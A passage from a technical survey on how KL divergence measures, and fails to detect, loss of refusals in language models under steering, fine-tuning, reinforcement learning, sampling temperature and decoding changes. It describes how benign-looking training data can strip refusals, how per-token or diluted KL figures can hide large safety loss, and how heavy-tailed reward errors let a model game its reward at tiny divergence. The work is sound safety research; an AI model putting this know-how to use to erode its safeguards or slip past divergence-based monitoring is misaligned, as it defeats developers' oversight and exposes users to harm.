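D_R is the part of the KL divergence that comes from refusal tokens. Suppose a single refusal token has a probability of 90% in the original model. D_R is 0.23 nats if steering lowers that probability to 70%, and −0.05 nats if steering raises it to 95%.

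D_R can be negative because it leaves out the other tokens. When a refusal token gains probability, the others must lose some, and in the full KL their positive terms more than cancel the negative one. In the 95% case, the full divergence is 0.02 nats if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. D_R can't fall below about −0.37, but it has no upper limit. It isn't strictly a divergence, since a value of zero doesn't mean the two distributions match.

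Li and Kasneci use D_R to repair steering vectors that make a model less safe. Their method, CAST, learns a direction to remove from the vector by minimising D_R(original‖steered) over the first four tokens of the original model's responses to harmful requests. CAST allows negative values, so the repaired vector can make refusals stronger than they were without steering.

Two constraints prevent the method from making the model refuse everything. On harmless requests, D_R(steered‖original) must average no more than zero, which discourages extra refusals. On prompts that test the vector's intended effect, the full KL divergence between the repaired and unrepaired versions must average no more than 0.003 to 0.005 nats per token over 16 tokens. This second limit is set in advance, but it restricts divergence from the unrepaired steered model instead of the original model. The method enforces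 both limits with penalties that grow while a limit is exceeded, so it satisfies them only approximately.

Li and Kasneci tested CAST on vectors for three behaviours, including power-seeking, with plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The table gives average attack success rates, as scored by StrongREJECT's judge:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | CAST |
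|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

CAST restored most or all of the lost safety and usually kept most of the intended effect. Refusals of harmless requests in XSTest rose by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with no steering. But when Li and Kasneci dropped the constraint on false refusals in a test on Llama, these refusals rose by 13.2 points.

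These results show that D_R is useful as a training target, but they don't show that it tracks judged behaviour better than full KL. Li and Kasneci chose D_R partly because full KL would also penalise changes that the steering is meant to produce, and they don't compare the two as predictors. To compare them directly, researchers could calculate both for many steered models and check which better predicts the change in judged attack success.

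### When a model refuses in other words

D_R doesn't distinguish a lost refusal from a reworded one. If "Sorry" is on the list and its probability falls from 90% to 10%, D_R is 1.98 nats whether the lost probability moves to "Sure" or to "Unfortunately", as long as neither is on the list. Full KL doesn't distinguish these cases either if "Sure" and "Unfortunately" started out equally likely.

Li and Kasneci built their lists from the most frequent tokens in each model's refusals, getting 17 tokens for Qwen and 10 for Llama. The Llama list doesn't include "sorry". Both lists include "can", which also appears in "I can help", so a switch from "I can't" to "I can" may show up only at the token after "can". "I" also appears in lower case in the lists, and models treat "i" and "I" as different tokens. Unless the lower case is only a typesetting choice, the measure misses "I", the first word of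 many refusals.

Azizi and colleagues found that a list of stock phrases can miss many refusals. On 50 responses from unsteered Mistral-7B, their keyword-based method counted 12% as refusals, while a language model judge counted 52%. Mistral often called a request illegal and unethical without using any of the expected phrases. Their method searched finished text, whereas D_R compares token probabilities, but D_R would also miss refusals if its list lacked the words a model uses to refuse.

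The four-token window also misses refusals that come after a longer introduction. D_R can also record a loss of safety when a model switches from a flat refusal to a safe completion, such as general safety advice that withholds the harmful details. The new answer is harmless and more helpful, but it may no longer contain the listed words.

A tester can avoid dependence on wording by having a judge label complete responses, then putting the refusal rates before and after steering into the two-group formula from the worst-case calculation. This method gave the 0.26 nats for Llama's fall from 92% to 67%. Rewording a refusal doesn't change the result as long as the judge still recognises it as a refusal. But the method needs many sampled responses when refusals are very common or very rare. It also gives an optimiser no gradient, which is why Li and Kasneci used token probabilities instead.

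## Refusal lost after training with a small measured divergence

Unlike steering, training changes a model's weights. Developers often add a KL penalty to training to keep the model close to the one they started with. The prompts they use to measure KL divergence after training largely determine whether a small value is good evidence that the model's refusals have survived.

### What a KL penalty controls

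In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximise is the average over the training prompts x of

E_Q[r(x, y)] − β KL( Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x) )

Here P is the starting model, Q is the trained one, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could adjust the responses to each prompt separately, the best Q would be P with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

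Suppose a faulty reward function gives 1 for complying with a harmful request and 0 for refusing, and the starting model complies once in 10,000 responses. Training also subtracts a penalty of β for each nat of divergence from the starting model. With β = 1, the model that maximizes reward minus penalty complies 0.027% of the time, at a divergence of 0.0001 nats. With β = 0.1, it complies 69% of the time, at 5.7 nats. The optimal divergence depends on both β and the size of the reward.

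The penalty covers only the prompts in the training data. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to do sums can also change how it answers a request for a weapon. If no such request appears in training, the penalty has no term for that change.

### One harmful prompt in a thousand

Even when training includes harmful requests, averaging over prompts can again hide a large change in how the model responds to them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and training changes the model's behaviour only on that prompt, raising the probability of a harmful response from 0.0001 to 1. The divergence on that prompt is 9.21 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.009 nats per response. If responses have 300 tokens and the developers log divergence per token, the logged figure is 0.00003 nats.

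The small average divergence is correct, and the average probability of harm across all prompts has risen by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the 6.8 points that Pinsker's inequality allows. But a user who sends the harmful request now gets a harmful answer every time.

If harmful requests make up a share w of the prompts and the average divergence is κ, the average on harmful requests alone can be as high as κ/w. To guarantee an average below 0.1 nats on requests that make up one prompt in 1,000, the overall average would have to be below 0.0001 nats. If the prompts include no harmful requests, the overall average puts no limit on the divergence on harmful requests.

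### Restoring refusals in a reasoning model

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models can run with this reasoning switched on or off. At all four sizes tested, switching it on raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe final answer. The largest rise was from 31.7% to 40.8%, and the smallest, from 18.3% to 20.0%, could be chance. The weights are the same in both modes, so a limit on how far training moves the weights would not detect this change.

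They then tried to make one reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer. It gives more unsafe responses than Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was trained from (15.4% against 10.5%). The paper reports KL divergence for the attempt to make VibeThinker safer but not for the reasoning training that produced it, so the loss of safety may or may not have come with a small divergence.

One repair method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with a KL penalty. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The other two methods used evolution strategies, which score randomly altered copies of the model and move the weights towards the better copies. One of these, ESPG, also pulled the weights back towards their starting values at every step.

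All three methods trained the model with a guardrail, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. Latif and colleagues removed it for the test because people who download an open model may not use one. They sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests and tested the models on 200 maths problems.

| Model | Unsafe responses without guardrail | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
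| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| After GRPO with a KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| After evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| After ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |

During the GRPO run, the logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. The unsafe rate hardly changed, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.9 to +1.6 points. The run failed to restore refusals but did not reduce them, although a reduction could not have been ruled out from the logged KL alone.

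The divergence looks small partly because it is measured per token. Responses in this run averaged between 750 and 800 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token comes to nearly 1.5 nats per response. In the worst case, that is enough to raise an unsafe rate of 15.4% to more than 90%. Someone who put the per-token figure into Pinsker's inequality would wrongly conclude that the rate could move by no more than 3 percentage points.

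The logged figure may also be too low. The software estimates KL from the tokens it samples, using the formula

κ = e^δ − δ − 1

where δ is the log of the starting model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. Averaged over tokens drawn from the trained model, κ equals the KL divergence. But the training software sampled with settings that discard unlikely tokens, while κ used the full probabilities, and Latif and colleagues warn that the result is not an unbiased estimate.

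The error can be large. Suppose the starting model gives one token a probability of 5% and another 95%, and training cuts the first to 0.1%. The true divergence is 0.046 nats, and in this formula nearly all of it comes from the rare token. A sampler that keeps only the most likely 95% of the probability never picks that token, so the logged value is only 0.0012 nats.

### Why the guardrail matters

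Latif and colleagues raise a more basic objection to treating the logged KL as a safety guarantee. A bound on KL limits changes in behaviour only for the prompts and instructions used to measure it. They computed the penalty with the guardrail in place, so it does not limit changes in plain chat.

A model might refuse 99.9% of harmful requests when the guardrail is present, both before and after training. The divergence measured with the guardrail could then be zero even if the refusal rate without the guardrail fell from 85% to zero. Under the Fisher approximation used for steering, some weight changes have almost no effect on outputs in one context and a large effect in another.

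The divergence was measured in the wrong context for assessing plain chat. Dilution by ordinary prompts was not the problem, because 80% of the GRPO training prompts were harmful requests.

The experiment only partly illustrates this. With the guardrail, GRPO's average score on validation prompts rose to about 0.91 out of 1, but the test without the guardrail showed no detectable gain, so the improvement did not carry over. It is mathematically possible for damage to go unnoticed in the same way, but this run did not demonstrate it.

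After the run, the model also solved ten fewer maths problems, mainly because more of its responses ended without a final answer. The difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it may be partly chance.

ESPG's result is also evidence against judging a change's effect by its size. ESPG's pull towards the starting weights should have kept the model closer to them, yet ESPG reduced unsafe responses by 3.8 points more than the version without the pull. The paper does not report how far either model's weights moved. Latif and colleagues also trained each version only once, used the same judge for training and testing, and did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

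### Equal learning, unequal loss

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compare models that start out alike and then receive identical training. They made several copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 500 million more tokens of web text and another on the same amount of safety text, which described harmful scenarios and criticised unsafe drafts. After the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing, the two copies refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests.

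Next, they trained both copies on tasks unrelated to safety. Two runs used GRPO with a KL penalty, one on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the other on combining given numbers to reach a target. The third used direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Later training | Task accuracy, web / safety copy | Refusal lost, web copy | Refusal lost, safety copy |
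|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | 59.4% / 58.7% | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reaching a target number | 40.0% / 39.8% | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Preference pairs | | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

Lu and colleagues argue that the difference in refusal can't come from how far training moved the copies, because the copies learned the arithmetic equally well. But two models can reach the same accuracy with different amounts of divergence, and the paper reports no KL divergence for the arithmetic runs.

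The preference training provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues measured the change in weights for only one pair of runs, and the two copies changed by almost the same proportion, 0.1667% and 0.1668%. They also estimated the KL divergence on ordinary preference data, using only the most likely tokens, and got 0.0162 per token for the web copy and 0.0146 for the safety copy. The safety copy's divergence was about 10% lower than the web copy's, but its loss of refusal was about 25% lower. A developer could not have worked out from either measure how much refusal each copy had lost.

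Greedy decoding may have exaggerated the losses. For example, if training lowers a model's probability of opening with a refusal from 51% to 49%, and it otherwise opens with compliance, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats and sampled responses hardly change. But under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely opening, the model goes from always refusing to never refusing. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding to measure refusals, so part of the loss could come from prompts on which the model was already close to complying.

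The loss of refusal also didn't clearly make the responses more harmful. A safety classifier matched the refusal counts on 97% to 99% of responses, but found at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the copies. The safety copy also refused more borderline harmless requests, so it kept a general tendency to refuse.

The advantage of safety text may not extend to fully trained models. It depended on the safety text coming last, and it shrank as the text made up less of the model's training. After preference training, the difference between the copies was 9.1 points when the extra text equalled about 1% of earlier training and about 0.5 points when it equalled 0.0125%. A second 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia, showed the same pattern as OLMo, with losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points.

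### Does the direction of training explain the loss?

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal loss depends on what a model has to change to fit its training data. If the model used to refuse some harmless requests and training teaches it to answer them, it may learn to refuse less in general, including on harmful requests that never appeared in training.

The training examples in this test were harmless requests that the original models tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. A safety classifier flagged none of them. After this training, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, up from 1%. The average harm score rose from 1.01 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5, so many of the new responses were only partly harmful or not harmful at all. The refusal rate on ordinary instructions rose only from 3.0% to 3.5%, so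 a developer who checked only those instructions would not have noticed the change.

How often the original model refused the training requests was, by itself, a poor predictor of how much refusal it would lose. The model initially refused 94% of the requests in one dataset and 91% in another. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset and 69% after training on the second. Wang and colleagues think the first dataset let the model learn a narrow rule that applied only to the training requests, while the second forced a broader change. When they kept the answers and the number of training steps fixed and ruled out such narrow rules as far as they could, training on data that drew more initial refusals led to more harmful responses.

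These results fit the argument about direction, but they don't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size. A model that begins by refusing is further from the desired answer, so training it on that answer probably also changes it more.

The comparison of weight updates is also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the full matrices they examined, the update from their data had similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 to two updates from openly harmful training. The update from ordinary versions of the same requests had almost the same similarities, 0.11 and 0.29.

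In the 5% of weights where their update and the ordinary one differed most, they found that their data's update had a higher cosine similarity to harmful training (0.13 and 0.23) than the ordinary data's did (0.04 and 0.20). These differences are small and come from short runs on 100 examples. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an update, and none of these comparisons measures KL divergence from the original model.

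Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the same requests but replacing the harmless answers with refusals to reverse what the model learns from them. If the direction of the change is what matters, the model should still refuse harmful requests after this training. It did, and the failure rate fell to 0% in both versions of the experiment.

But the models also refused most or all harmless requests. One version had learned a single stock refusal and gave it in response to every harmless instruction in the test. The other, trained on 154 different refusals, refused 66.5% of the harmless instructions. A model that refuses everything passes any test of harmful requests, whatever caused the change. The refusal data had far less variety than the 1,000 different answers in the original experiment, which could explain why the models refused so many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues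 therefore describe this control as "attempted and unresolved".

### Measuring the change where refusals happen

Other evidence suggests that a measurement can track refusal loss if it targets the right behaviour. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal representations of Llama-3-8B before and after training on ordinary instructions. It built one internal direction from the difference between harmless and harmful prompts, and another from the difference between complying with a harmful request and refusing it.

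When Zhang and colleagues gave the trained model harmful prompts, its internal values had moved a long way towards compliance in the middle and later layers, but only slightly along the direction for recognising harm. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. The researchers conclude that the model could still recognise harmful requests but had become more willing to answer them. The clusters are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its responses.

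They then scored individual training examples by how far each would push the model towards compliance. They report that the scores distinguish riskier from safer subsets of two ordinary datasets on three models. The scores measure movement inside the model rather than setting a divergence budget, but the result shows that measuring movement towards compliance can be informative when the overall size of an update is not.

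The two-group formula shows why the same should hold for KL measured on harmful prompts. If sampled responses followed the rates that Wang and colleagues report, a rise in non-refusals from 1% to 94% would require an average divergence of at least 4.1 nats on those prompts. A developer who measured KL on harmful prompts alone would easily detect this, but averaging in 999 unchanged ordinary prompts for each harmful one would reduce it to 0.004 nats.

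The findings are compatible because a small KL measured on harmful prompts limits how much refusals can change, but one measured on ordinary prompts provides almost no information about them. If a model's average probability of a harmful response to a set of requests is 0.1%, and training produces an average KL of 0.01 nats per response on those requests, the new average probability can't exceed about 0.8%. A large KL on harmful prompts doesn't necessarily mean that refusals have weakened, since it may come from new wording or safer answers.

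The limit applies to users only if the developers measure KL with the instructions and sampling settings that users will have, and sum it over whole responses. They must also measure it on harmful requests that were not in the training data. Even then, the limit holds only for the average over those requests, and it does not cover requests of a different kind.

### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

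A KL penalty can fail even when developers measure the divergence on the right prompts, according to two theoretical papers. The first, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), treats a reward as the true value of a response plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the size of the error grows, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and be no more useful than before.

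To see how this works, suppose training raises the average reward by about 10 by making very high-scoring responses slightly more common. It could give a 1% probability to responses that score above 1,000, or a 0.001% probability to responses that score above 1,000,000. The divergence depends on how rare such scores were in the original model:

| Responses made more common | New probability | KL if P(score > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(score > t) = e^(−t) |
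|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Scores above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail in the third column, aiming for more extreme scores produces the same gain with far less divergence. With the light tail in the fourth column, the divergence required stays at about 10 nats. If the extreme scores are all errors, the gain achieved at low divergence is worthless.

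The result shows that such models exist, not that ordinary training will find them. It also holds only for rewards with no upper limit. Latif and colleagues used a reward between 0 and 1, for which a small KL guarantees a small change in average reward on the same prompts. The loss of refusal in the arithmetic experiments is a separate problem, since those rewards measured the task correctly but did not cover refusals.

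Kwa and colleagues also tested several reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, so the warning is mainly about rewards that developers might use in future. As a partial remedy, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to 100 million as the KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore rules out the reward gain that a small KL allows. More generally, it limits the change in average reward whenever the reward has a finite variance under the original model.

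### Staying close to an imitator

The second warning concerns the reference model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) considers a reference model that has learned to imitate trusted people. Developers want the trained model to stay close to those people, but the divergence penalty keeps it close only to the imitation.

In a situation unlike anything in its data, a good imitator gives strange actions some probability, because the data can't rule out that the people it imitates would take them. Suppose those people would take a certain action once in a billion times, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. Making that action certain requires 20.7 nats of divergence from the people but only 4.6 from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of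 its data. Once something unprecedented has happened, simple behaviour that earns a high reward can require little extra divergence from the imitator, even if the people would never behave that way.

The proof assumes a near-ideal imitator and a highly capable agent, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as described. But current models do show a related weakness. Angell and colleagues estimate that, for the request about spreading prejudice, making harm certain would take 15.9 nats of divergence with the original wording and 1.3 with the worst paraphrase. A penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point protects refusals poorly on prompts where the starting model is already close to complying.

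Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a more cautious imitator. It would give an action substantial probability only if all its plausible explanations of the people's behaviour did, and would ask for help when those explanations conflicted. A model that stayed close to this reference would also stay close to how the people behave, but the proposal is so far theoretical.

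## Refusals and safe completions under changed conditions

Most of the experiments so far treat a refusal as the safe answer to a harmful request. With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training for safe completions, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). For a model trained this way, the number of refusals is a poor measure of safety, and a divergence figure is harder to interpret.

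### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to comply with safe requests and decline unsafe ones. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, fully answered one technical request but flatly refused a request for the same information in more suspicious words.

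Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first learns from examples of direct answers, safe completions, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 (a severe or definite violation) to 1 (full compliance with the policy), and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing the task, or by explaining the problem clearly and offering a useful alternative.

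Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward, the product of the two, is 0.1. A safe overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6, and a complete harmful answer earns nothing. But an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.8 earns 0.72. The formula strongly discourages severe violations, but it can reward a mild violation more than a fully safe answer.

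### Results on dual-use requests

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. They compared two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A language model graded every response as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

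In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use requests safer and left overall safety on openly malicious requests about the same. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point in the controlled pair, but the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score, so almost any safe alternative would have raised the score.

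Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Controlled pair, refusal / safe completion | o3 / GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% / 90% | 85% / 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% / 53% | 32% / 56% |
| Change in clearly unsafe responses | down 33% | down 50% |

Yuan and colleagues also graded the severity of unsafe responses on a four-level scale from negligible to high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

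The share of unsafe responses that are severe can fall just because a model gives more mild ones. If a model has ten unsafe responses, five of them severe, and training adds five mild ones, the severe share falls from 50% to 33%, though there are still five severe responses. This doesn't explain the biorisk result, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses than o3. It may affect the result for the controlled pair, in which safety fell slightly on malicious requests for illicit help.

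OpenAI notes in its GPT-5 system card that its models now score almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, so the test no longer detects small improvements. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that, in its own comparisons, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals.

### A few decisive tokens

Safe completions are a hard case for a divergence test. Suppose a model answers a dual-use request with a 300-token safety overview. At one point, it has a 99% chance of referring the user to official documentation and a 1% chance of stating an exact quantity that makes the answer harmful.

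If a perturbation raises the probability of the quantity to 50% and changes nothing else before or after it, the sequence-level divergence is 1.6 nats, or about 0.005 nats per token. A change of style that adds 0.05 nats at every token produces a total divergence of 15 nats, about nine times as much, but may leave every answer safe. If a model offers a safe completion once in 1,000 responses and otherwise refuses, making it always give one requires a divergence of at least 6.9 nats, though the harm probability may stay at zero.

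A judge can tell these changes apart, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show how much excess detail a safe completion contains. In the invented example below, two models have the same harm probability. The severity score is 0 for a safe response, 0.2 for one that is slightly too detailed, and 1 for full instructions.

| | Model trained to refuse | Model trained for safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 98% | 98% |
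| Slightly too detailed | 0% | 1.9% |
| Full instructions | 2% | 0.1% |
| Largest harm probability at 0.1 nats | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Average severity | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Largest average severity at 0.1 nats | 0.109 | 0.043 |

With a yes-or-no label, the worst cases are identical. To find the worst average severity, the ideal adversary uses a tilt that depends on the score:

Q(y) ∝ P(y) e^(λs(y))

Here s(y) is the severity of response y, and the adversary raises λ until KL(Q‖P) reaches the budget. When every severity is 0 or 1, this tilt is the same as in the two-group calculation.

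The result depends on the score assigned to each level, and five slightly detailed answers may not do as much harm as one set of full instructions. A tester can avoid choosing scores by calculating a separate worst case for the highest level. At a divergence bound of 0.1 nats, the largest probability of full instructions is 10.9% for the first model and 3.7% for the second.

### Temperature as a tilt

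Developers can also change a model's output distribution without touching the prompt or the weights. The most common way is to change the temperature T, which controls how random the sampling is. If the network gives token v the probability p(v), the software samples it with probability

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all tokens w. A temperature of 1 leaves the network's probabilities alone, lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and 0 means greedy decoding. Temperature therefore tilts each token's probability by a factor that depends on how likely the token already was. If the first token alone decides between refusing, partly helping and complying, the effect is:

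| Temperature | Refuse | Partly help | Comply | KL from temperature 1, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.16% | 0.029 |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1.3 | 83.2% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 0.024 |

The tilt has nothing to do with harm. If compliance were the likeliest option, a lower temperature would make harm more common.

Temperature also determines whether a KL budget makes sense. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible response, so allowing even a harmless rewording makes KL(Q‖P) infinite. A tester who wants a finite budget has to use a P with some randomness.

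### Do refusals change from one run to the next?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures. Larsen ran each combination five times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random choices. A Claude model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five labels were not all the same.

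| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

On average, disagreement rose from 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet the overall compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help with the request.

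Tilting could produce the same pattern with coherent text. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of complying with each of 96 prompts and a 60% chance with each of four others. Greedy decoding complies with those four every time, so the average compliance rate is 4%. At temperature 1 the average falls to 2.5%, although any of the 100 prompts can now get a harmful answer.

Many of the disagreements involve partial help. Labels varied across a prompt's 20 runs for 24.9% of prompts. That figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal and to 17.8% when he counted it as compliance. A partial answer could be a good safe completion or a harmful leak, and these labels don't distinguish the two. Requests for copyrighted text were also by far the least stable, so some of the instability involves a different kind of harm from weapons or self-harm.

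The judge caused some of the remaining disagreements. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5 gave identical text in all five greedy runs, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. If that rate held for all 876 prompts, judge error alone would produce about 51 of the 81 disagreements for this model at temperature 0. For Llama, the same check found only one mixed-label case in 643.

Larsen recommends several samples per prompt, because a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses only 92.5% of the time on Llama. But a majority label is a poor reference for a red team because it doesn't measure the harm probability. A prompt that produces 19 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions still counts as a refusal.

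### A change that should make no difference

Speculative decoding is a useful check because in theory it shouldn't change greedy output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model keeps only those it would have generated itself. The method is faster because the target model can check several tokens at once.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the outputs of Llama and Qwen models with and without speculative decoding. The main experiment had 16,783 samples. The extensions had 48,072, of which 44,066 had a matching comparison. The other 4,006 came from a 70-billion-parameter model run only with speculative decoding.

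One extension used a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% for the normal draft. Paired with an unchanged target, it produced text identical to the normal draft's in all 4,006 samples. The target's check therefore worked as intended at temperature 0, but Kadadekar makes no claim about higher temperatures.

In the main experiment, 9.3% of the compared outputs differed from the target's own, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding in the arithmetic. A keyword-based classifier changed its safety label for ten of these 267 outputs, or 0.35% of all comparisons. A tester who perturbs a model and sees labels change at about that rate can't attribute those changes to the perturbation.

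Switching to a less precise number format had a much larger effect on the text. Only 36% to 53% of outputs stayed identical (the abstract mistakenly gives this range as the share that changed, according to the detailed results). Refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, still changed by at most one percentage point.

Kadadekar also makes a stronger claim, that every safety rate in this comparison stayed equivalent to within three points. This is doubtful because one rate moved by 2.7 points, and a change that large could pass a three-point equivalence test only if its standard error were below about 0.2 points. Kadadekar puts the smallest effect the study could reliably detect in a single comparison at 7.4 to 8.3 points, which implies a much larger standard error.

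### Are stock refusals outliers?

Later training is a harsher change than a new temperature, and it often weakens refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because a stock refusal is an "outlier mode", meaning that the original model assigns its wording a low probability and that the wording is nearly the same for every harmful request. A model can quickly learn such a response and easily lose it.

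Half of Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with the same few words, while the most common opening for ordinary instructions appeared about 1% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned this within roughly 100 steps. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence about as quickly. Both fixed responses produced much larger gradients at the start of training than responses written for each request. However, the responses written for each request were also longer, and the comparison doesn't control for length.

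They then trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests, with different kinds of safe response to the harmful ones. The alternative they propose, NEST, explains why the particular request is harmful and redirects the user. Afterwards they trained every model on 10,000 harmless examples and tested it on AdvBench:

| Model | Safe responses in training | Harmful responses before later training | Harmful responses after |
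|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| | Written by a chat model | 46.5% | 63.8% |
| | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| | Written by a chat model | 18.3% | 73.2% |
| | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| | Written by a chat model | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% |

NEST gave the lowest harmful response rate at both stages on every model, but it didn't always limit the increase between them. On Qwen, the rate rose by 29.9 points with NEST and 25.6 with stock refusals, so NEST's advantage there came entirely from a lower starting rate. On Llama, it rose by 25.5 points with NEST and 38.0 with stock refusals, which supports the claim about retention. Even with NEST, every model ended up giving harmful responses more than half the time.

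NEST also did better after training on school maths problems. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the Llama model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the NEST version.

A cleaner test used only safe responses that the model had written itself. Zhang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B by preference optimization and varied which of these responses it learned to prefer. After later training, 58.6% of the model's responses were harmful when they had chosen the safe responses most probable under the model, compared with 65.8% when they had chosen the least probable. Before that later training, the model taught the most probable responses was slightly more harmful (14.8% against 12.9%), so here the difference does come from retention.

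Their measure of likelihood is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity also rises when the trained model's own responses are varied, so it isn't a divergence. A long response can have low perplexity and still be unlikely as a whole. In the Llama experiment, stock-refusal training gave a perplexity of 38.4 and refusals of about 17 words, while NEST gave 3.6 and about 71 words. Assuming 1.3 tokens per word, a typical stock refusal has a negative log-probability of around 80 nats under the original model, and a typical NEST refusal around 117. So "low density" fairly describes the tokens in a stock refusal but not the refusal as a whole.

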